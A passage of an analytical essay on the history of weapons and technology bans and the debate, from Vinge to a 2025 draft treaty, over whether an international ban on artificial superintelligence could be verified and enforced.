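The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states go on making them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first. Armies mostly kept that promise in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of reprisal, noting that Germany used gas extensively but never against powers that could retaliate with gas.

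The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, goes much further. It bans making and keeping the weapons, and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects members' sites. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists according to how much lawful use they have, with different reporting rules for each, so that ordinary industry can continue. It has 193 members. Inspectors watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

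Outside the nuclear field, only two major arms-control agreements since the Second World War have required verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the other is a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Inspectors can do more about chemical weapons than biological ones partly because a large chemical arsenal fills warehouses and takes years to destroy. Microbes multiply, so a count of existing stocks is a poor guide to what a state could soon have.

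Even so, the OPCW can only oversee the destruction of weapons that a state declares. Syria joined the organisation in 2013, under threat of American attack after a nerve-gas massacre near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again, including chlorine, which has many civilian uses. The United States bombed Syrian military sites twice, and OPCW members took away Syria's vote in 2021. Scharre and Lamberth argue that Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons because he did not fear his victims, who could not retaliate in kind.

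Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. The next year Britain accused it of using a nerve agent on a former spy in England, which Russia denied. Members of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did in its first 25 years. A right to inspect does little to improve the chance of detection if governments are reluctant to use it.

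The chemical ban has survived these violations because small ones don't decide wars. A state that hides a few tonnes of chemical weapons can use them to murder an exile or terrorise a town, but not to conquer a rival that has obeyed the ban. Inspectors who find 95% of the world's chemical weapons have therefore done most of their job. If nuclear weapons were banned and inspectors missed 5% of them, one state could be left with a monopoly.

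### Bans made early

Some bans apply to technologies that hardly anyone has built or used. Scharre and Lamberth think such bans are easier because no army depends on the weapon yet and no office exists to defend it, but also harder because governments don't know what they are giving up. American officials had the same difficulty with the hydrogen bomb.

The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success. In the early 1990s armies were close to being able to field lasers that would permanently blind soldiers, and in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to do this. Many armed forces could build such weapons, but none has fielded them, although the ban has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to how narrow the ban is. Governments gave up very little, because the ban allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and let an army disable an enemy in much the same way.

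Human reproductive cloning means creating a child who is a genetic copy of another person. It became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned it, and the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty against it in 1998. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. The United States still has no federal ban. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly, but nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born.

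The bans probably deserve only some of the credit. Most attempts to clone mammals fail, often with dead or sick offspring, and a cloned child would give its makers no power over anyone. A related case suggests that one team could easily have broken the rule. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. His colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He wanted recognition, so secrecy would have defeated his purpose, and anyone hoping to become famous for the first human clone would also have to reveal it.

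In July 1974 a group of American researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, until someone had assessed the dangers. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Researchers in open laboratories seem to have kept to the pause. But it lasted only about seven months, its supporters expected to resume work, and few of them lost much by waiting. They also had no influence over Soviet military laboratories, which were taking up genetic engineering in the same years.

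Scientists tried a voluntary pause again in January 2012, when flu researchers stopped work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year. From 2014 to 2017, the American government suspended funding for a wider range of such studies. Unlike an open letter, the suspension put financial pressure on scientists, but only on those who wanted government funding.

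### Encryption and knowledge that copies freely

American controls on encryption tried to restrict knowledge instead of weapons or materials. In 1954 the government classed cryptography as a munition, making it a crime to export it without a licence. That was practical while codes relied on special machines and few people outside governments needed them. By the 1970s banks and other businesses wanted encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Two years later other researchers published RSA, a practical way to do this.

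The controls then forced American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad than at home. In the 1990s exported products were usually limited to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every possible 128-bit key would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long. In January 1997 a graduate student using a network of university computers found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

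By then strong encryption was already available abroad. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program, PGP, in 1991, and activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have given users strong encryption but let police with a court order decrypt their communications. It abandoned the idea in 1996 after protests from companies, scientists and civil-liberties groups. A federal court ruled the same year that source code is speech under the American constitution. In 2000 the government dropped most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption software.

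One disclosure was enough to defeat the controls. If 100 people have a program and each has an independent 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000 people, it falls to 0.004%. A stolen bomb design is less damaging because the thief still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who copied PGP had everything needed to use it.

But encryption is a poor test of a worldwide ban. Americans could lawfully use strong encryption at home, foreigners could write their own, and companies lost sales while the export controls lasted. A government will also get little support for suppressing a technology that its own banks need.

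### Comparing the results

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. "Value" means the value to whoever would break the ban or restriction.

| Case | Value | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Modest for nuclear powers, perhaps high for others | Very low | Dozens of states | Open programmes ended, but a huge secret one continued |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate, mainly against people without protection | High for large stocks, low for small ones | Dozens of states | Declared stocks destroyed, some later use |
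| Blinding lasers | Low, because dazzlers are legal | High once an army uses them | Many armed forces | None fielded |
| Human reproductive cloning | Low | Low, unless the makers want fame | Specialist laboratories in many countries | No confirmed birth |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975 | High in the long run, low for a few months | High for published work, low for secret work | A small but growing group of laboratories | Pause held in open science, then gave way to rules |
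| Encryption software | High | Low | Anyone with a computer | Controls mostly dropped |

Whether a ban holds seems to depend more on the value of the banned technology than on inspection. The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have held without inspectors, while the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and has still been violated. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the two factors are not independent. Governments send inspectors where they expect cheating, so a treaty with inspectors will often have a worse record than one that nobody wants to break.

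Scharre and Lamberth offer a larger sample. They list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster-munitions treaty of 2008. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if a few states broke the rules. A tally of their verdicts gives this result:

| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 24 |
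| Mixed or partial success | 5 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 59% succeeded, which is much better than sceptics of arms control might expect. But that figure now looks too high. The successes include the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which have since lapsed, and the treaty against anti-personnel land mines, which Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because they fear Russia.

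Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and usually give more weight to its value. A ban is more likely to work if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, others can see whether they do, and only a few countries need to agree. Complete bans have done better than attempts to permit submarines and bombers but forbid certain uses of them, which collapsed in wartime. A ban's legal form hardly matters, since the superpowers refrained from deploying neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons on a large scale even though no treaty required it.

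Scharre and Lamberth reject the idea that states ban only useless weapons. Most armies have given up gas, even though it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. This is a fair reply, but gas is still much less useful than nuclear weapons, and they themselves say that military value has prevented nuclear disarmament.

Their definition of success has a more serious weakness, because it doesn't account for what states would have done without the agreement. The ban on weapons on the moon counts as a success, though it is hard to see what military use they would have had. Some attempts also overlap, and chemical weapons appear in four entries. The list is good evidence that restraint is common, but much weaker evidence that treaties cause it.

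### The technologies nobody built

A ban on a technology that nobody wanted is weak evidence about whether bans can stop one that everybody wants. Suppose that a nearly worthless technology stays unbuilt 97% of the time without a ban and 99% of the time under a ban that works. Finding it unbuilt under a ban multiplies the odds that bans work by only 1.02. Now suppose that a tempting technology stays unbuilt 10% of the time without a ban and 60% of the time under a ban that works. Finding it unbuilt under a ban multiplies those odds by six. If the cases are independent, it would take about 88 nearly worthless technologies to provide as much evidence as one tempting one.

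The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people make the opposite mistake more often. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, he argues that people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the technologies that nobody built. When historians do find such a technology, they may assume it would never have worked. Miller makes a similar argument about sanctions.

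Maas's examples include radiological weapons, weather control in war, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. He also includes an American programme to build "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency cancelled in the early 1990s. His working list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more study. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

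That conclusion depends on how tempting the technologies were. Maas says that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine, but batteries were also heavy and gave a short range. He accepts that some governments stopped because a project looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of political infighting. He finds only "a few cases" in which restraint reflected real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure, and these cases are the most relevant to prohibition.

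In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he warns against ruling out awkward cases too quickly. His example is the wooden towers, hundreds of feet tall, that the Kushan empire built in the second century in what is now Pakistan. Lightning burned them down, so they left little trace, while smaller stone buildings elsewhere survived. He recommends including unusual societies in the history of technology and weighing each case separately. This would reduce the bias in what historians study, but they would still have to estimate how much a government or inventor gave up.

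AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes that estimate part of its method. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases that its researchers have investigated:

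- Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could save some countries billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, but political decisions and local protests have stopped or slowed it.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines sooner, but ethics boards made such trials rare.

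AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms are strongest when regulations back them. Regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful and get little credit if they approve something good, so they lean towards refusing. Restrictions on use can also slow development, because builders get less practice. American reactors stopped getting cheaper after about 1970, and safety rules eventually raised their construction costs tenfold. But a taboo can break quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

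The group's main doubt is whether any single country or company had much to gain from acting. If geoengineering costs $10 billion a year and brings the world $1 trillion, a country that receives 1% of the benefit only breaks even, so it has little reason to pay for the rest of the world. The makers of a Covid vaccine likewise could not have collected most of what an earlier vaccine was worth to others. These cases show that societies can forgo enormous benefits, but a government or company that expects to keep most of the benefit would be harder to hold back.

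Advocates of a ban on ASI also use more everyday examples. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists American limits on drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing, and argues that society already restricts far less dangerous things too much. These examples answer the claim that progress is unstoppable, but not the last-to-disarm argument, because a government enforces these rules on its own citizens, and a country that left hairdressing unregulated would not endanger its neighbours.

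All three comparative projects find reasons why AI would be harder to restrain. Scharre and Lamberth think "no AI" would be a less clear rule than "no gas", because AI is a general-purpose technology with fuzzy boundaries, though states might still ban particular military uses. According to Maas, states and companies have more easily abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop, made no money along the way, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. He considers these features absent or weaker in AI. AI Impacts adds that two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, so preventing most of them prevents most of the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban only as effective as the limits on nuclear power would not be enough.

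## 1993 to 2022: the argument is applied to artificial general intelligence

In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity and thought that progress would then escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. He also thought that no law could prevent it, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation would bring such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

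In Vinge's version of the argument, unlike the nuclear one, every step toward the technology brings an advantage. A partly built bomb is worth little, so a state gives up nothing by stopping work unless it is close to finishing one. A company can sell even a slight improvement to its software at once. Rivals could therefore reach superhuman AI through a series of profitable steps, even if none of them had set out to build it.

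This makes a ban harder, but it doesn't show that a ban is impossible. If all governments were in deadly fear of the last step, each would prefer that nobody took it, so they would be in an assurance game. Vinge did not explain why they could not agree to stop short of it, and he cited no earlier ban that had failed. He used the same reasoning against safety rules built into the machines. He thought strict rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

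### Joy, Kurzweil and the choice between broad and narrow bans

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a similar forecast and drew the opposite conclusion. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in Wired (2000), covered genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He worried most that engineered organisms and machines might copy themselves, so that a single accident could spread without limit. He thought the only realistic choice was what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

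Joy took arms control as his model. He described the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 as a form of relinquishment, because under it nations would have handed their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. His "shining example" was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. He wrote that the United States had realised such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so its research might end up arming rogue states and terrorists.

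That decision is a good precedent for giving something up first, but a poor one for verifying that others have done the same. Joy expected relinquishment to need verification like that for biological weapons, on a far larger scale. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added some. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even at great personal sacrifice. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but not until 14 years after the convention took effect.

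Joy admitted that the problem was harder than in 1945. Nuclear technology had divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and instruments could detect radioactivity. But companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to look into trade secrets and private research. He also wrote that anyone can copy ideas, which, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining.

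Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose optimistic forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied the same year. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he argued that the new technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos in MIT Technology Review, he added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for people, companies and nations. He also thought that banning a whole field would push the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. Another reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's ideas on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject.

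Kurzweil did accept narrow bans, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. The ban on blinding lasers has held partly because it is similarly narrow. But a narrow ban needs a recognisable line between what it forbids and what it allows. The Foresight guideline has one, and Kurzweil offered nothing as clear for AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he doubted that anyone could yet devise a strategy to guarantee safe AGI. He hoped instead that a society with good values would build machines that shared them.

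### McGinnis: a ban would favour the worst states

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, answered Joy at greater length. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wrote about "strong AI", by which he meant machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He thought computers would probably match the hardware capacity of the brain between 2025 and 2030. His argument against relinquishing AI has five steps:

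1. Computing power is central to military power. The United States had 10 Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and the Pentagon's research agency was spending billions of dollars on projects that relied on computing. Nations are therefore unlikely to give up AI alone.
2. If the United States did so anyway, rogue nations would have more reason to develop AI. The world would also suffer, because the United States profits from global peace and has the strength to maintain it.
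3. A worldwide agreement would meet the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea showed how hard it is to make rogue states give up weapons, and international institutions could not verify even a nuclear ban.
4. AI would be harder to verify. A bomb requires a few known technologies and a large infrastructure, whereas researchers might reach strong AI by many routes. They could work in a garage, or at institutions no richer than a college.
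5. Even a government that banned AI research only at home would struggle to enforce the ban, because the results would be so profitable.

McGinnis had four objections to Joy's oath. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their scientists keep it. Industry would pay scientists well to break it. And scientists who wanted to keep it could not tell which discoveries would eventually advance AI.

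He wanted the American government to fund "friendly AI" instead, AI that would not use its autonomy to harm people. He thought people feared hostile machines because they treated them as human. Evolution made animals put their own welfare first, but engineers need not build machines that way. He conceded that a will to power might still emerge, especially if developers bred AI systems by making them compete. He thought a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people, and believed programmers could prevent this by making it take account of human values. Since officials did not know enough to set requirements or offer a prize, he proposed starting with a small programme of research grants judged by panels of scientists, like those for medical research. If friendly AI stayed ahead of other kinds, it could help people find defences against them.

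McGinnis supported some of these steps much better than others. His drone figures show that armies wanted more automation, but people piloted the Predators remotely, so the figures are weak evidence of the military value of AGI. The defiance of two governments does not prove that a treaty must fail, because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build a bomb. It would prove this only if a single holdout could gain a decisive advantage, which McGinnis did not try to show.

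McGinnis's claim about garages looks less plausible now. Google trained PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, on 6,144 specialised chips, and no college had comparable equipment. Cheaper methods might still let small groups do such research one day. But if he had been right about garages, another part of his case would have been weaker. He welcomed AI weapons partly because they favoured rich countries, above all the United States. A technology that anyone can build in a garage favours the weak, and the United States gave up biological weapons partly to avoid creating such a weapon.

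The most serious difficulty with McGinnis's argument is that other governments can use it too. He trusted the United States and other advanced industrial nations to handle AI more responsibly than their rivals. A Chinese or Russian official who trusted his own government more would conclude that his country must not fall behind either. If each country followed this advice, which is sensible for each individually, they would be in the arms race that a ban was supposed to prevent.

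### Regulating research, outlawing AGI and restricting hardware

By 2014 enough people had written about the risks of AGI to justify a survey. Kaj Sotala, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published one as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They considered regulation and outright bans separately and reached different conclusions about them.

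They were "generally supportive" of regulating research. Yampolskiy had already proposed review boards modelled on those that oversee medical studies, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban on a project. But he and Sotala saw several obstacles:

- **No clear definition.** Attempts to draw a line between AGI and "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, had failed. A regulator could not easily say what the rules covered.
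- **Large rewards.** AGI would be valuable in many industries, so companies would lobby against strict rules. Developers who thought the fears exaggerated might obey the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose.
- **Every capable nation has to join.** A single country that refused might cause a catastrophe.
- **Restraint may tempt rivals.** If AGI gives its first builder an immense advantage, limits in one country might make others work faster.

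Sotala and Yampolskiy were less worried than McGinnis about secret projects. They accepted that AGI would need less infrastructure than a bomb, but pointed out that advanced research usually requires large investments, which other governments might notice without watching everybody.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected a ban on AGI. The American writer Bill McKibben had argued in 2003 that societies can turn away from technologies, citing China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's from firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither retreat lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. McKibben had also cited the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but both had reasonable substitutes and AGI probably has none. Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up permanently.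 This is a fair objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a temporary ban, since Japan's restrictions lasted for more than two centuries.

Their survey also covered two proposals to restrict hardware. Anthony Berglas, an Australian software engineer, had suggested outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, though he later decided this could not work. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in chips depended on a few very expensive factories, which governments could regulate easily and nobody could build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed restrictions on hardware along with other kinds of relinquishment, without answering Branwen's point.

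Branwen's point matters because controlling chip production could require fewer countries to cooperate than banning research would. Suppose that 20 countries have researchers who could build AGI, and that each has an independent 90% chance of keeping a ban. The chance that all 20 keep it is only 12%. If AGI requires chips that only three countries can make, and each has the same independent 90% chance of enforcing controls, the chance that all three enforce them is 73%. Such controls would not affect chips that customers already had, and they would fail if researchers learned to build AGI with ordinary computers.

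The table compares how three of these works supported the main premises of the argument against a ban.

| Premise | Vinge | McGinnis | Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives its holder power over rivals | Assumed for every advance | Argued from drones and military spending | Argued from automation and possible military uses |
| A rival's restraint increases the incentive to build | Not claimed, only that others would continue | Asserted in one sentence | Supported only by citing earlier works |
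| Nobody can check compliance | Not discussed | Argued from the many routes to AI and its low cost | Partly disputed, because large projects are visible |
| One holdout can defeat a ban | Assumed | Assumed | Argued from the chance that AGI would improve too fast to stop |

### Does a rival's restraint make building more tempting?

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited four works for the claim that limits on AGI research in one country might speed up research elsewhere. The oldest, *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1966) by C. M. Cade, appeared 27 years before Vinge's talk. The others are McGinnis's essay, *The Artilect War* (2005) by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and *Singularity Rising* (2012) by the economist James Miller. McGinnis asserted that American relinquishment would give rogue nations "greater incentives" to develop AI, but did not say why they would be greater than in a race.

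His claim is stronger than the usual prisoner's dilemma argument. In the earlier table for that game, a side gains 1 by arming whether its rival arms or disarms, so the rival's restraint does not make arming more attractive.

A rival's restraint increases the temptation to build only if becoming the sole holder of AGI brings a larger gain than avoiding defeat in a race. If sole possession is worth 10 instead of 4, a country gains 7 by building when its rival abstains and still only 1 when its rival builds, so McGinnis would be right. But if sole possession is worth 4 and falling behind means conquest, worth −7 instead of 1, a country gains 9 by building when its rival builds and only 1 when its rival abstains, so the rival's restraint would remove most of the reason to build.

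Miller's own example suggests that fear may matter more than ambition. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought that a nation losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected to lose most of its own people in the retaliation. A government that desperate would be terrified of falling behind, so credible restraint by its rival should calm it. Miller nevertheless expected most nations to break a treaty, but his reason was that they could pursue AGI in secret, not that a rival's restraint would provoke them.

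The wartime atomic bomb project gives some evidence for both views. Joy wrote that Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists at Los Alamos partly out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists thought the work should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy attributed the decision to continue mainly to momentum, because the first test was only weeks away. The project is an imperfect test of the two views because the United States was still fighting Japan.

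### Better inspectors, a standing treaty and a different order of inventions

Other writers of the period accepted that an AGI treaty would be difficult and looked for ways to make it easier. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of AI, examined the question in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009). An intelligence explosion would occur if an AI designed a more intelligent AI, which designed a still more intelligent one, and so on until AIs were far more intelligent than humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his view that AGI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. He also thought that AI could help enforce an agreement by searching data from large-scale surveillance and wiretapping for signs of forbidden research.

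Elsewhere Shulman suggested that machines could serve as treaty inspectors. A country could give a machine unlimited access to its secrets if the machine's designers made it able to report only violations. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman later described, because the inspection would not expose the country to attack.

But both sides would have to trust the machine. Each government would want proof that its rival had not hidden a way for it to extract other information or conceal violations. The machine might also need abilities close to those the treaty forbids. Shulman's proposal could therefore help preserve an agreement once fairly advanced AI existed, but it would be less useful to governments that wanted to stop development before then.

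In 2013 the lawyer Grant Wilson published a proposal for regulating AGI that Sotala and Yampolskiy called possibly the most detailed so far. Under his treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another dangerous field of research. If so, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring for abuse of dangerous technologies, and some oversight of scientific publications.

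Wilson's plan has an advantage in timing. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had suggested that governments might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that showed the public and policy makers that AGI was possible. They thought AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a new treaty. A treaty signed in advance would need only a decision by its experts. But it would not solve the problem of enforcement, and a government that hoped to win the race could refuse to sign or dispute the experts' findings.

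In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value. He noted that an imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but not for a machine that could destroy the world if the ban were broken once. He thought governments might do better to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and recommended slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. With nanotechnology, for example, people would want defences in place before many countries had the weapons.

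This approach avoids much of the last-to-disarm problem, because nobody has to give up the technology permanently. Suppose AGI would take 20 years to build and a reliable way to control it would take 25. Slowing AGI by three years and speeding up the safety work by three would reverse the order. A ban would have to last at least five years to do the same. But rivals still have to accept the delay, and a country that ignored it would reach AGI first, without the safety work.

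People also have to know which research is protective. Sotala and Yampolskiy, for example, wrote that better computer networks might help a dangerous AGI spread but might also be harder to attack. Goertzel and Pitt even favoured working on AGI early, while primitive hardware would keep progress slow.

### Grace's case for slowing down

*Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, a December 2022 essay by AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace, criticised the assumption that nobody could slow AI. Grace wrote mainly for people who already thought that AI might destroy humanity. She found that many of them dismissed slowing it as impossible or extreme without examining the possibilities.

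She distinguished slowing AI from stopping it everywhere. Researchers can choose other topics, companies can delay projects, and governments can impose safety requirements. Each step might gain some time without a treaty that binds every country. The argument that a ban is useless if anyone escapes it is therefore weaker when the aim is delay. But a country that slows down alone may still lose its lead to rivals.

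Grace also listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or abandoned. One was a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes sore throats and rheumatic heart disease. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Rules can therefore hold back an extremely useful technology for decades. But vaccine makers would have earned only a small part of the benefit, and no country risked defeat by going without the vaccine.

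Her most important argument was about the incentive to race. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains power over the loser. If AGI would kill everyone, including its makers, the race to build it would be what she called a suicide race, and nobody would have a selfish reason to win. Between these extremes, the incentive depends on how likely the parties think a catastrophe is.

Suppose the earlier payoffs also include a catastrophe worth −20 to everyone, while building AGI alone is worth 4 if it goes well and mutual restraint is worth 3. If the chance of catastrophe is d, building alone has an expected payoff of 4(1 − d) − 20d, or 4 − 24d. This is less than 3 when d is above about 4%, so a government could prefer mutual restraint even if it thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

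Even then, a government may not hold back on its own. If its rival will build AGI anyway, and a second project would add nothing to the danger, the government does better to build it too, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way and it avoids falling behind. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each government needs to believe both that AGI is dangerous and that its rival will hold back. Vinge had imagined governments that shared the fear and still could not stop. Grace's argument gives them a reason to try, but they would still need a way to check on one another.

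## Since 2023: what a ban on AGI research would forbid, and how it could be checked and enforced

Governments that wanted to prohibit artificial superintelligence would have to decide exactly what to forbid, because nobody knows how much more research it would take to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave one detailed answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They admitted that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

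### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test a system for that, so the draft forbids steps towards ASI. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. The consultants of 1946 used the same method when they proposed to outlaw any national uranium mine, whatever its purpose. Scher and colleagues also want development to stop before anyone builds AGI that could take over AI research, so in practice the ban covers much of AGI too.

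The main limits apply to training, in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model to set the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The draft measures the size of a training run by the arithmetic operations it takes:

- **More than 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion):** forbidden.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed only if the developer hands over its code and data for review, uses approved techniques, and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
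- **Less than 10²²:** allowed without permission.
- **Further training of a model that already exists:** forbidden above 10²³.

Developers had passed the top limit well before Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. The agreement would let people keep using these models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The agreement's technical staff could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine.

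A limit on compute alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The draft therefore would also restrict research on four subjects: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. Officials would forbid some of this work and supervise the rest. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden part. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

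That last condition will be hard to apply. Sotala and Yampolskiy found in 2015 that attempts to draw a line between AGI and narrow AI had failed, and Scher and colleagues do not draw a firm one either. They leave the decision to the technical staff, who would answer researchers' questions and could change the rules immediately for 30 days if they saw a danger. This is flexible, but researchers could not always know in advance whether a project was legal.

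### Registering every cluster of more than 16 chips

A limit on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models.

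An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a training run might use only 40% of that. At that rate, 16 chips would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,600 would take about 18 days. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

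The table uses the slower assumptions and adds the date by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
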